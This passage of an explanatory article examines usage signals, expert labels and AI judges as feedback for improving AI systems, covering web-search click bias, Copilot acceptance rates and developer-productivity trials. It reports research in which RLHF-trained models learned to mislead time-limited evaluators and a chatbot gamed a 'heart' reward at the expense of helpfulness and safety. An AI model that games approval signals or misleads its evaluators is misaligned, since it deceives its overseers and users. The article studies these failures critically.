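# Usage data, expert labels and calibrated evaluators as signals for improving AI systems

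## What an improvement signal measures

After releasing an AI system, developers keep changing it. They rewrite its instructions, swap one model for another or train the model further, and each time they need evidence about which outputs were good. This evidence comes mostly from three sources: records of what users did with the outputs, judgments by people who know the subject, and scores from a second AI model that reads the outputs. All three are called "feedback", but they measure different things, so a system that improves on one can stay the same or get worse on another.

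Eight cases follow: clicks in web search, coding assistants measured by the code developers keep, OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the medical test HealthBench, correcting a judge's score with a few hundred labels, a judge built from fifteen code directories that experts had scored, a model trained on its own verdicts, and the number of true answers needed to keep such training from going wrong.

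*Evaluating your AI models in the wild* (Henley, 2024) describes a Microsoft team that released an AI feature to a small group of users and counted how often they invoked it. The counts looked good, and people were using the feature several times over. When the team logged more detail, it found that users were accepting the suggestions, immediately undoing them, and coming back because the first attempt had not been good enough. The count was accurate, but it was a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of the one they want, and the feature's failures increased it.

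### The loop

Every such signal is used in the same loop. The system produces outputs, and a person or program attaches a signal to them, such as a click or a grade. The developer can use the signal to select the higher-scoring variant, or to train the model by adjusting its parameters so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The resulting system produces new outputs, which receive the next round of signals. The model being selected or trained is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning that distinguishes it from the evaluator that scores it.

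*Physical AI* (2026), which deals with robots, splits one round into four steps: collect a batch of data with the current policy, filter it and add it to the stock, train a candidate, and accept the candidate only if it beats the current policy on a held-out set gathered under conditions absent from training. Without the last step, the only evidence that the candidate is better is the signal that trained it. Evaluators need a similar safeguard. An *audit set* contains cases that are new to both the policy and the evaluator and have trusted answers. Developers use it only to check the evaluator.

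*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on feedback from its users and then tested the result with users. Users can long-press a message to leave a heart. The team trained a model on a million messages, most without hearts, to predict the probability that a message would get one. They then used that prediction as a reward in training a larger model, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, hearts rose by 9.7% when the new reward had a small weight and by 28% when the weight was three times as large.

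### Where signals come from

A *usage signal* is a record of what a user did with an output, such as a click, a copy, an acceptance, an edit, a follow-up message or a thumbs rating. It costs almost nothing per item because people use the system anyway, and clicks reach the developer within seconds. Deliberate ratings are much scarcer. Henley estimates that fewer than 10% of users touch the thumbs buttons, and at Meta about one message in a thousand gets a heart. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) reports 495 thumbs-down in three months from an in-house NVIDIA assistant that handled about 2,000 queries a week, or roughly one for every fifty queries if traffic held steady.

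A thumbs-down also doesn't show what went wrong, so NVIDIA's staff had to read the complaints. In 26 of them, the assistant had sent the question to the wrong specialist module. For instance, it sent a question about vacation days in Canada to the module for public holidays. The team estimated from about half the sample that another 3.2% came from a bad rewording of the question. The team went on to repair these two faults, which accounted for fewer than one in ten thumbs-down.

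Follow-up messages are more plentiful and contain more detail. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found feedback in more than half of what users wrote late in long conversations. Most of it was complaints. Praise was rare, and some came from users whose improper request the model had just granted. Using the content of the complaints to improve a model helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

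An *expert label* is a judgment of one output by a person with the knowledge, time and materials to check it. A label that lacks any of the three is weaker. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid evaluators $1.50 to $3 for a three-minute verdict on a reading question and $1 to $9 for a ten-minute verdict on a short program. These evaluators had a time limit, and the researchers call verdicts from experts without one too expensive for large-scale training or evaluation. Expert labels therefore tend to number in the hundreds or thousands and take days or weeks to arrive.

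Experts can also make mistakes. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had four physicians rate 150 answers to patients' questions written by GPT-3, an early language model. In a follow-up, physicians who knew which answers came from the model rated them well below doctors' answers, but ratings from a separate group who did not know showed no significant difference. An expert label is therefore better evidence when the expert does not know where the output came from.

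A *judge* is a language model that scores or passes the outputs of an AI system. It delivers a verdict in seconds for a small fraction of an expert's fee, and a developer can buy as many verdicts as the budget allows. The verdicts alone don't show how often the judge is wrong. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers and asked a model to repair them, once with a user's complaint and once without. They then selected the cases where only the repair that used the complaint had worked, and showed both versions to a strong judge. The judge picked the correctly repaired answer in 80.9% of cases when a small model had done the repairs, but in only 54.6% when a large model had.

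That result favours user feedback over judges, with some qualifications. The "user" in this experiment was the same model that had planted the error, so its complaints were far better informed than ordinary ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also ran the comparison on real conversations, where the judge did even worse. But those figures are limited evidence, because the automated check of which answer had fixed the problem agreed only weakly with human annotators (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

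### Used, liked, useful, correct

Much of the confusion about these signals comes from treating four properties of an output as one, although an output can have any of them without the others. An output is *used* if someone acts on it, for example by clicking or accepting it. It is *liked* if someone approves of it. It is *useful* if the person does better at their task with it than without it, and *correct* if it is true or does what the task specified.

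The Microsoft feature was used but wasn't useful. Henley (2021) describes the opposite case in *When users never use the features they asked for*. He built exactly what developers told him they wanted, and he had a good deal of evidence that they needed it, but they didn't use it. The study by Shekar and colleagues shows that people can also like answers that are incorrect. Lay readers called 95% of the accurate medical answers valid, along with 87% of the inaccurate ones and 81% of those written by doctors. An answer counted as inaccurate if most of the physicians had marked it as doubtful or worse.

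A model can give correct answers without being useful to the people who consult it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some could consult a language model, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web search. When given the full scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, less often than the control group.

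In 16 of 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's opening message left out part of what the model needed. When a model did mention a relevant condition, the user often failed to include it in their final answer. An expert grading the models' answers to the complete scenarios would have found that nearly all of them mentioned a relevant condition.

The models in that trial (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) date from 2024, and the result depends on who uses them. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 participants, in which students with a language model reached the right diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, against 32.4% without one. Medical students probably know better which symptoms to report and can recognise a good suggestion, though the two trials also differed in their tasks. Measuring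 how useful an output is to a particular person requires a comparison group, which none of the three signals includes by default.

### Two systems and their acceptance rates

Suppose a company must choose between two systems and has only acceptance data. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 80% | 60% |
| Right answers that users accept | 70% | 80% |
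| Wrong answers that users accept | 40% | 80% |
| All answers that users accept | 64% | 80% |

Users accept 64% of system A's answers. Accepted right answers make up 56% of all its answers (0.8 × 0.7), and accepted wrong answers make up 8% (0.2 × 0.4). System B's answers are equally convincing whether they are right or wrong, so users accept 80% of both. B's acceptance rate is 16 percentage points higher than A's, although B is wrong twice as often.

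Collecting more data does not help, because it only reduces sampling noise, and sampling noise did not put B ahead. With a hundred answers from each system, the sixteen-point gap is about 2.6 standard errors, which a cautious analyst might still question. With ten thousand answers from each, it is about 26 standard errors, and nobody will question it.

Users are acting as evaluators here, and two numbers describe any evaluator that accepts or rejects. The *true-positive rate*, or sensitivity, is the share of correct outputs that it accepts. The *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts (one minus the specificity). Subtracting the second from the first gives *discrimination*, which is 0.30 for A's users and zero for B's. Zero means that the evaluator cannot tell right from wrong. If $c$ is the share of right answers, $t$ the true-positive rate and $f$ the false-positive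 rate, then

$$\text{acceptance} = f + c\,(t - f).$$

Correctness affects approval only through the second term. When discrimination is zero, that term is zero too, and B's approval rate would stay at 80% however often it was right. The lay readers in Shekar and colleagues' study had a discrimination of 0.08, which is close to zero. By the formula, if a medical system's accuracy rose from 40% to 80%, its approval rate among such readers would rise from about 90% to about 93%.

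The formula also shows that usage tracks correctness only if users can check the output and act on what they find, and do so about equally well for every system compared. If users accepted 70% of B's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, as they did with A's, B's acceptance would fall to 58%. A would then lead, as it should, but its twenty-point advantage in correctness would appear as only a six-point advantage in acceptance.

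Some tasks come close to meeting that condition. *Physical AI* reports that improvement loops for robots have worked best where success is easy to detect, and that early large-scale work concentrated on grasping because a robot can sense for itself whether it is holding the object. For software, Henley advises logging whether users later undo, edit or keep a suggestion they accepted, and what they write in place of one they rejected.

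### When the signal becomes the target

The two rates depend on the model's outputs as well as on the users. Wen and colleagues trained small models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method in which a model learns to score well with a reward model that imitates human verdicts. Evaluators with limited time then judged outputs from before and after training. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across three set-ups, while correctness barely changed. The evaluators' false-positive rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one question-answering set-up, from 46.7% to 70.2% in the other, and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, correctness improved and wrong answers misled people far less often.

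The models had only about seven billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger models, but its direction is worrying. Training on acceptance can turn System A into something like System B, so B need not be a rival product.

*Over-optimisation* means pushing a proxy up past the point where the wanted quantity stops rising or begins to fall. *Reward hacking* means raising the reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. Meta's experiment produced both. When trained too hard on hearts, the model closed its messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", and helpfulness scores dropped further as the weight on hearts grew. Safety scores also fell. Han and colleagues nonetheless summarise the training as maintaining helpfulness and safety, which is too favourable a description of the heavier setting.

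Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the scores from Meta's heart predictor correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that users actually gave. But Meta had not trained any of those versions directly to collect hearts, so the correlation could not show how well the predictor would work as a training target. The correlation also measured accuracy at predicting hearts, which is different from predicting helpfulness.

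*Self-reinforcement* is a loop in which a system's outputs shape the signal used to select or train its next outputs, so the signal confirms the system's errors instead of correcting them. If a model gives the wrong dose for a drug and the judge makes the same mistake, the judge marks the answer correct, and the next round of training makes that answer more likely.

### What makes an evaluator calibrated

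A developer can use an evaluator that makes mistakes, provided its error rates have been measured. The JCGM, the international committee that publishes the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines calibration as establishing how an instrument's readings relate to known standards under specified conditions, then using that relation to turn a new reading into a result. For AI outputs, expert labels serve as the standards. A *calibrated evaluator* is one whose error rates have been measured against expert labels on outputs like those it now scores, and whose scores the developer interprets or corrects using those error rates.

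Machine-learning researchers more often use "calibrated" for a model whose stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the answers it rates 70% likely to be right are right. An evaluator can have either property without the other. If 60% of System B's answers are right, an evaluator that gave every one of them a 60% chance of being right would be perfectly calibrated in the probability sense but useless for telling the right answers from the wrong ones. Another evaluator might state no probabilities and only pass or fail each answer. If a developer knows from expert labels that it passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the developer can use its pass rate to estimate what share of answers are right.

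The phrase "outputs like those it now scores" is the hardest part of the definition to meet, because training changes the outputs. The programming evaluators studied by Wen and colleagues accepted three in ten wrong programs before the model was trained and nearly half afterward, so a developer who relied on the earlier measurement would have underestimated the later error rate.

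## Clicks in web search, and how their biases are corrected

Usage signals have a longer history in web search than in chatbots. Researchers proposed tuning a search engine on its users' clicks as early as 1996, and people commonly took a click to mean that the user endorsed the page. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tested that interpretation in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* by recording where people looked before they clicked.

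### What searchers saw and clicked

The participants were Cornell undergraduates, who answered ten questions with Google. Five questions required finding a particular page, such as the homepage of Michael Jordan, the statistician, and five required finding a fact, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is. The first round had 34 students, 29 with usable eye recordings. In the second round, which had 22 students (16 with usable recordings), the researchers used a program to alter Google's results page before it reached the browser. One group saw Google's own order, another saw the top two results swapped, and the third saw all the results in reverse order. None of the students suspected any manipulation.

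Five people who had not done the searches then ranked the results by how promising their Google titles and snippets looked. The researchers avoided trained assessors because they wanted to compare clicks with what ordinary users would say if asked. The rankings are therefore weaker than expert labels. When two judges each had a preference between two results, they agreed 89.5% of the time.

Students looked at the first and second results about equally often but clicked the first far more. That would be harmless if the first result were simply better, so the researchers separated the searches by which of the two the judges had preferred. These are the counts for searches in which a student clicked exactly one of the top two:

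| | Clicked the first | Clicked the second |
|---|---|---|
| Google's order, judges preferred the first | 19 | 1 |
| Google's order, judges preferred the second | 5 | 2 |
| Top two swapped, judges preferred the first | 15 | 1 |
| Top two swapped, judges preferred the second | 10 | 7 |

Across both groups, students chose the better-looking result 34 out of 36 times when it came first, but only 9 out of 24 times when it came second. These counts are small and come from at most 22 students, so the exact shares are imprecise, but the difference is in the same direction in both groups.

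Joachims and colleagues use the term *trust bias* for people's tendency to take a high rank as a reason to click. People also rarely click results they haven't looked at. Students' attention fell after the second result and again around the sixth or seventh, where they had to scroll. Together, these effects produce what is usually called *position bias*, in which results near the top get more clicks than equally relevant results lower down.

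Relevance still affected clicks. The average click landed at position 2.66 in the group that saw Google's order, and at 4.03 when the list was reversed. If students had followed position alone, the average would have stayed at 2.66. If they had clicked the same pages regardless of position, it would have moved to about 8.3 in a list of ten. By this rough arithmetic, the average moved about a quarter of the way from 2.66 to 8.3.

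Clicks also depended on the quality of the other results. Among clicks in the top five positions, students who saw the reversed list chose results that the judges had ranked 3.27th on average, compared with 2.67th for the other students. A click therefore means something like "the best of what I looked at", so even a bad search engine gets many clicks. Reversing the list reduced clicks only from 0.80 to 0.64 per query.

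### How a ranking keeps itself in place

Suppose a search engine ranks two results by how many clicks they get. Result A suits 40% of searchers, and result B suits 60%. Everyone looks at the first position, half look at the second, and people click whatever they see that suits them. These numbers are invented to illustrate the feedback loop between ranking and clicks.

| Clicks per 1,000 searches | A shown first | B shown first |
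|---|---|---|
| Result A | 400 | 200 |
| Result B | 300 | 600 |

If A starts on top, it gets 400 clicks per thousand searches to B's 300, so the engine keeps it on top. After ten thousand searches the count is 4,000 to 3,000, which looks like overwhelming evidence for A, even though A is the worse result. If B had started on top, it would have stayed there, because the clicks reinforce whichever order the engine began with.

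The loop keeps the worse result, A, in first place only while less than two-thirds (0.4/0.6) of people look at the second position. Above that share, B would overtake A on raw clicks. The share is much lower for results far down a page, so even a much more relevant result there may never get enough clicks to rise.

### Reading a click as a comparison

One way to deal with position bias is to use clicks only to compare pages, instead of counting them as votes for a page. The 2005 study tried a rule that treats a clicked result as better than every skipped result above it. If someone clicks the first, third and fifth results, the third counts as better than the second, and the fifth as better than both the second and the fourth. The rule gives no information about the first result, because nothing was above it, or about results below the fifth, which the user may never have seen.

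In the first round, 80.8% of these comparisons matched the judges' preferences. Guessing would have matched 50%, and the judges matched each other 89.5% of the time. Agreement was 88.0% under Google's order, 79.6% with the top two results swapped and 83.0% with the list reversed, but given the small samples, neither change made a significant difference. The rule still works when the order changes because it only uses cases where a user chose a lower-ranked result over a higher one, so trust in the ranking can't produce a false comparison.

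High agreement can be misleading. Another rule is that a clicked result is better than the unclicked one just below it. This rule's agreement was 84.1% in the first round, which appears better, but Google's order was usually right already, so someone who blindly clicked the first link for every query would have scored 62.4%. When the list was reversed, the rule's agreement was only 70.0%.

The judges in the second round assessed the pages as well as the snippets. Comparisons inferred from clicks agreed with their assessments of the pages 78.2% of the time, while the judges agreed with each other 86.4% of the time. A longer article on this research, *Evaluating the accuracy of implicit feedback from clicks and query reformulations* (2007), extends the finding to results from successive rewordings of a query.

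The comparisons can only contradict the current order. In the two-result example, suppose B is correctly ranked first. If liking A and liking B are independent, the user will skip B and click A in about 80 of every thousand searches, and each of those searches will yield the comparison "A beats B", but no search can yield "B beats A". A system trained only on these comparisons therefore tends to reverse the ranking.

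### Weighting clicks by the chance of being seen

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, keep every click but change how much it counts. They use a simple model of the user, also described in *To Model or to Intervene* (2019), in which a person looks at the result in a given position with some probability, called the *propensity*, and clicks if they look and judge it relevant. *Inverse propensity weighting* divides each click by the propensity of its position. A click at a position that one person in ten looks at counts ten times, because it also represents nine people who didn't look but would have had the same chance of clicking if they had.

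In the example with A on top, everyone looks at A's position, so its 400 clicks count as 400. Half of people look at B's position, so its 300 clicks count as 600. These are the clicks each result would have received if everyone had seen both, and B correctly comes out ahead.

To train a ranking system, the researchers put these weights into a measure of how bad a ranking is. For a candidate system $S$ and $n$ logged searches,

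$$\hat{R}(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\sum_{\text{clicked } y}\frac{\text{rank of } y \text{ under } S}{p(\text{position where } y \text{ was shown})}$$

The numerator is where the new system would put a clicked result, and the denominator is the propensity of the position where the user found it. Lower is better, because a good system puts the results people want near the top. From the 1,000 searches with A on top, the score for keeping A first is

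$$\frac{400 \times 1/1 \;+\; 300 \times 2/0.5}{1000} = 1.6,$$

and the score for moving B to the top is

$$\frac{400 \times 2/1 \;+\; 300 \times 1/0.5}{1000} = 1.4.$$

So the weighted measure prefers B. Without the weights, the scores are 1.0 and 1.1, and A stays in place. The weighted scores also equal the true ones, since $0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 2 = 1.6$ and $0.4 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 1 = 1.4$. This holds in general, on average over many searches, because a relevant result in a position with propensity $p$ contributes with probability $p$ and counts $1/p$ when it does, so the two cancel. The method doesn't need to assume that unclicked results were bad, because they don't enter the sum.

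The method estimates the propensities with a small experiment. The search engine occasionally swaps its top result with one lower down and compares how often people click the same document in each position. Since the document hasn't changed, the ratio of the two click rates estimates the ratio of the propensities.

Joachims and colleagues first tested the weighting on clicks simulated from the human relevance ratings in a Yahoo dataset. In the simulation, users saw the tenth position 10% of the time, and about a third of all clicks landed on irrelevant results. As the number of clicks grew, a system trained with the weights approached the performance of one trained on the ratings. A system trained on raw clicks hardly improved with more data, but it did better than the weighted system when clicks were few, because large weights on a few clicks make the estimate noisy. Errors in the propensities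 were tolerable when they overstated how visible rarely seen positions were, but harmful when they understated it.

After a week of swaps on a live search engine for scientific articles, they trained on 21 days of its clicks. To compare two systems, they mixed the results of both into one list and counted which system's results drew more clicks. The weighted system beat the hand-tuned ranking in use on 87 queries and lost to it on 48. It beat the system trained on raw clicks on 95 queries and lost to it on 60. Both comparisons had many ties.

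### What the weights leave in

*Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (2020) says that, in theory, a model trained on weighted clicks converges to one trained with true relevance labels. "True" has a narrow meaning here. In the simulation, users clicked according to human ratings, with some random error, so weighted clicks could recover those ratings. In the live test, clicks decided which system was better. Neither test could have detected that a page was wrong if people liked to click on it.

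After weighting, the expected number of clicks per search follows the earlier formula for acceptance, $f + c\,(t - f)$, where $c$ is now the share of searchers for whom a result is relevant, and $t$ and $f$ are the chances that people click a relevant and an irrelevant result they have seen. Weighting removes the effect of what people saw, but the formula still includes the users' own error rates. The researchers prove that these errors don't change which ranking comes out best, as long as $t$ is larger than $f$. But their proof assumes that $t$ and $f$ are the same for every result, and in real searches both vary between results.

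One example is people who are satisfied without clicking anything. Someone who wants to know where New York's tallest mountain is may read the answer in the snippet and leave. If B's snippet satisfies half of the people it suits, B gets 150 clicks instead of 300. Weighting raises the 150 to 300, which is still fewer than A's 400, so the correction ranks B below A because B's snippet answered the question.

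Correcting for position can make results worse when a false answer is persuasive. Suppose 60% of searchers prefer B because its snippet gives a confident, specific and false answer, while A's snippet is true but duller. Raw clicks would have kept A on top only because it started there. Weighted clicks move B to the top, and data from more searches reinforces that ranking.

This method corrects trust bias only partly. The swap experiment measures how clicks change with position, so its estimates include some of the trust people place in the top spot as well as the chance that they look there. A single weight per position would correct for trust if it raised clicks on good and bad results in the same proportion, but the eye-tracking counts suggest that it mostly raises clicks on bad ones. Joachims and colleagues note that the model can be extended to let the click rates vary with position,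 but the system they tested did not do this.

Clicks can still carry information that an assessor lacks. An assessor rating results for "michael jordan" has to guess how many people want the statistician, whereas each searcher knows which Michael Jordan they want. No outside expert could label the results of a search through someone's own files. If relevance means "what this person was looking for", clicks corrected for bias are good evidence of it, and perhaps better than an expert's guess.

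### Copied answers

Chatbots produce few clicks, so researchers have looked for other traces of what users thought. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, work with copying. Several of them are employed by Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. They model a copy as the product of two yes-or-no variables:

$$\text{copied} = \text{liked} \times \text{acted}.$$

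Users copy an answer only if they like it and have a use for the copy. They often copy a good answer to a factual question into their notes, but they rarely copy a friendly conversation, however much they enjoyed it. When a user doesn't copy an answer, they may have disliked it, or they may have liked it and only read it.

When a user doesn't copy an answer, the method estimates how likely it is that they liked it anyway. Suppose the current model gives an answer a 60% chance of being liked and a 30% chance of being copied if liked. Then 18% of such answers are copied, 42% are liked but not copied, and 40% are disliked. Users liked 0.42/0.82, or 51%, of the uncopied answers, so training treats each one as about half good. If the chance of copying a liked answer were 90%, users would have liked only 0.06/0.46, or 13%, of the uncopied answers, and not copying would be stronger evidence of dislike.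 One component learns to predict whether users like an answer and another whether they copy the ones they like, and the method recalculates these percentages as both improve.

Wang and colleagues prove that this training is unbiased if the estimated shares are correct, but getting those estimates right is much of the difficulty. A log of copies shows only the product of two factors, the share of answers users liked and the share of liked answers they acted on. If users copy 18% of some kind of answer, the log fits "60% liked, 30% acted on" and "30% liked, 60% acted on" equally well. Search engines can separate the two factors by moving a result and measuring how its clicks change. This method infers both factors from the same log, without such an experiment.

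The researchers took three public datasets of rated answers, divided the answers into good and bad at the median rating, and simulated copies of some of the good ones. They then measured how much of the variation in the held-out ratings the reward model explained (its R², where 1 is perfect). Treating every uncopied answer as bad gave an R² of 0.12 on the HelpSteer dataset, 0.15 on UltraFeedback and 0.55 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The new method reached 0.31, 0.52 and 0.79, ahead of all fourteen other methods tested. Its advantage was largest when few good answers were copied.

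None of this measured factual correctness. HelpSteer includes separate ratings for correctness, but Wang and colleagues used its helpfulness ratings. The UltraFeedback scores came from GPT-4, so the "true" preferences in that dataset were an AI judge's judgments. PKU-SafeRLHF supplied ratings of how harmful an answer was. The researchers also trained two small chatbots with the resulting rewards, and another AI judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, rated their responses as safer.

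The simulation also leaves out the most worrying case, because its users never copy a bad answer. The paper notes that real copies can be noisy, for example because of misclicks. Copying a convincing wrong answer into a report is a harder problem than a misclick, because the user meant to copy it and others may do the same. This problem arises when real users accept code suggestions.

### Mouse movements and gaze

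In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to ask language models about topics from Wikipedia. The dataset covers 59 workers and 1,336 questions. In about half the cases, a worker saw two models' answers side by side and said which was better, while the website recorded the mouse position and a webcam estimate of gaze roughly every tenth of a second.

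The researchers then tried to predict the worker's choice. Reward models that read only the question and the two answers were right about 55% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked to pick the better answer, was right 53% of the time. A classifier that used mouse and gaze features reached 64%. People tended to read further into an answer they liked and spend longer on it. Mouse data was especially informative for long answers, which people had to scroll through.

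That 64% is probably slightly too high, because Chang and colleagues chose the fifty most useful features using all the data, including the cases on which they later tested the classifier. With all the features, accuracy was 61%, still higher than with the text alone. Layout affected behaviour here too, as workers read the left-hand answer faster than the right-hand one.

The classifier predicts the worker's own preference, which the set-up made a poor guide to truth. The researchers chose topics that workers would have heard of but not know well, and they say the answers usually contained no errors obvious to such readers. If a worker spent longer on a fluent answer with a subtle mistake, the classifier would have learned to favour that answer.

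Chang and colleagues then trained eight small language models, of one to four billion parameters, on the predicted preferences. GPT-4.1 mini scored the models on a ten-point scale before and after training. The average score rose by 0.12 when the predictions came from text features alone, and by 0.35 when they came from text and mouse features. Adding gaze features reduced the gain to 0.19, although they had made the classifier better at predicting workers' preferences. Training on the workers' stated choices raised the score by only 0.11, but it used a slightly different method because those choices came without confidence levels.

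The study also included a separate check on facts. For 30 questions, two workers each compared answers from a single model, Llama 3.2 3B, before and after training on mouse and gaze signals, and searched the internet to verify a specific claim in each answer. They found the trained model more factual in 28% of comparisons and less factual in 17%, a difference of about seven judgments out of sixty, which the paper does not mark as statistically significant. The check did not include the model trained on mouse features without gaze, which had produced the largest gain in quality. Chang and colleagues describe the training as making responses more factual, but a difference of about seven judgments is too small to support that claim.

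## Coding assistants trained and measured on what developers keep

When a developer accepts a code suggestion, the editor can record the acceptance and check later whether the code is still in the file. Code also has to run, so developers often find out within minutes whether a suggestion worked. Usage should therefore be more likely to track correctness in coding than in other fields.

### What GitHub's records predicted

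GitHub Copilot suggests the next piece of code while a developer types. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) tested whether Copilot's usage records could predict how productive its users felt. The researchers, who all worked at GitHub, emailed 17,420 users of the free preview and matched 2,047 survey responses to four weeks of records. Respondents rated their agreement with twelve statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", and the researchers averaged the ratings to measure perceived productivity.

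The records showed which suggestions a developer saw and accepted, and whether the accepted text was still in the file after 30 seconds and after two, five and ten minutes. The average respondent saw 1,872 suggestions and accepted 504. Ten minutes later, 382 of the accepted suggestions were still there in roughly the same form, including 241 that were unchanged.

Ziegler and colleagues had thought that persistence might be the better measure, because a developer who accepts bad code loses time reading it and more time deleting it. The correlations with perceived productivity went the other way:

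| Usage measure | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Share of shown suggestions that users accepted | 0.24 |
| Share of shown suggestions still unchanged after ten minutes | 0.17 |
| Share of accepted suggestions mostly unchanged after ten minutes | 0.04 |
| Share of accepted suggestions unchanged after ten minutes | 0.00 |

The second measure is the first multiplied by the last, so most of its 0.17 correlation probably comes from acceptance. Even the best measure, with a correlation of 0.24, accounts for only about 6% of the variation in how productive people felt.

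The researchers concluded that correctness itself was not what made Copilot feel useful. A rough draft that a developer reworks can help more than a correct but obvious line that saves a few keystrokes. That is plausible, but the survey could also have produced this pattern because developers feel helped when they accept a suggestion. If they repair it ten minutes later, the code is already part of their own program and, as Ziegler and colleagues point out, they no longer connect the repair with Copilot.

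Acceptance also varied with who was coding and when. Among users in the United States, the acceptance rate averaged 21.2% during weekday working hours, 23% on weekday evenings and nights, and 23.5% at weekends. People who normally coded only on weekdays accepted fewer suggestions than usual when they occasionally worked at a weekend, so the higher weekend average came from a different mix of people and projects. GitHub's researchers also found that junior developers accepted more suggestions and reported larger gains, although acceptance was linked to perceived productivity at every level of experience. A company that gains many junior users can see its acceptance rate rise without any change to the assistant.

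Ziegler and colleagues warn against making acceptance rate a target. A tool could raise its rate by cutting every suggestion in half and offering the halves one after the other. Suppose developers see 100 whole suggestions and accept 27. With split suggestions, they see 100 first halves, accept 27, and then see and accept the 27 second halves. That makes 54 acceptances out of 127, so the rate rises from 27% to 43% while the developers end up with the same code. The researchers still recommend the measure for comparing small changes to a model.

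*Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo* (Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a business-data company with 400 developers found Copilot's effect on productivity hard to measure after a short trial, and chose acceptance rate because GitHub recommended it. Developers accepted 33% of suggestions and 20% of suggested lines, 72% were satisfied, and they estimated their time savings at around 20%. The company concluded that Copilot had contributed significantly to productivity. But these figures measure only what developers accepted and how they felt, and GitHub had validated acceptance rate against developers' own sense of their productivity. The Zoominfo figures therefore can't show whether anyone finished work sooner.

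### Feeling faster and being faster

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured both in a trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each. For each task, a simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI. Fixing the tasks before the flip matters because an assistant can raise the number of lines or finished tasks by writing longer code or leading developers to split their work.

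Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. But according to the times they reported for each task, which the researchers checked against screen recordings, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers misjudged the effect of AI even though their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual time, both with and without AI.

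A usage log from this trial would have shown high use. In the tasks with screen recordings, developers used AI about five times out of six when they were free to, and many went on using Cursor, the AI code editor the trial supplied. Yet they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. Some also said working with AI took less effort, so continued use may have reflected a real reduction in effort rather than the speedup developers reported.

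The trial didn't test acceptance rate directly, so developers who accept more suggestions might still be faster than those who accept few. It does undermine GitHub's standard, perceived productivity, because developers can feel faster when they are actually slower. The slowdown was measured on large, mature projects, among developers who knew them intimately and used the tools of early 2025. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier trial in which 96 Google engineers worked on one complex task. It estimated that AI made them about 21% faster, with a wide confidence interval.

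The first trial's result is also out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment with newer tools and 57 developers. For the ten who had taken part in the first trial, tasks with AI took 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the other 47, they took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR believes AI probably saves developers more time than these estimates, because so many of them no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to join. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made these problems worse.

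The tool's popularity had damaged the comparison group that could have shown how useful it was, and the substitutes are weaker. METR (2026) also estimated time savings from transcripts of seven of its own staff working with a coding agent, and found factors between 1.5 and 13. The estimate includes only tasks that people chose to give to the agent, some of which they would never have done by hand, so METR treats it as a soft upper bound on the real gain. For the same reason, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about the value of their work instead of their speed. The median answers, as METR summarises them, were a gain of 1.4 to 2 times, though there are reasons to doubt the size. After the 2025 trial, the size of self-reported gains should be treated with caution even when the direction is probably right.

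### Faults that nobody sees

A developer could measure lost time, but a security hole may go unnoticed until someone attacks it. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, most of them students, short programming tasks in which a careless solution would work but be insecure. They randomly assigned 33 participants to use an assistant built on Codex, the OpenAI model behind the first Copilot, and the other 14 to work without one. Everyone could search the web.

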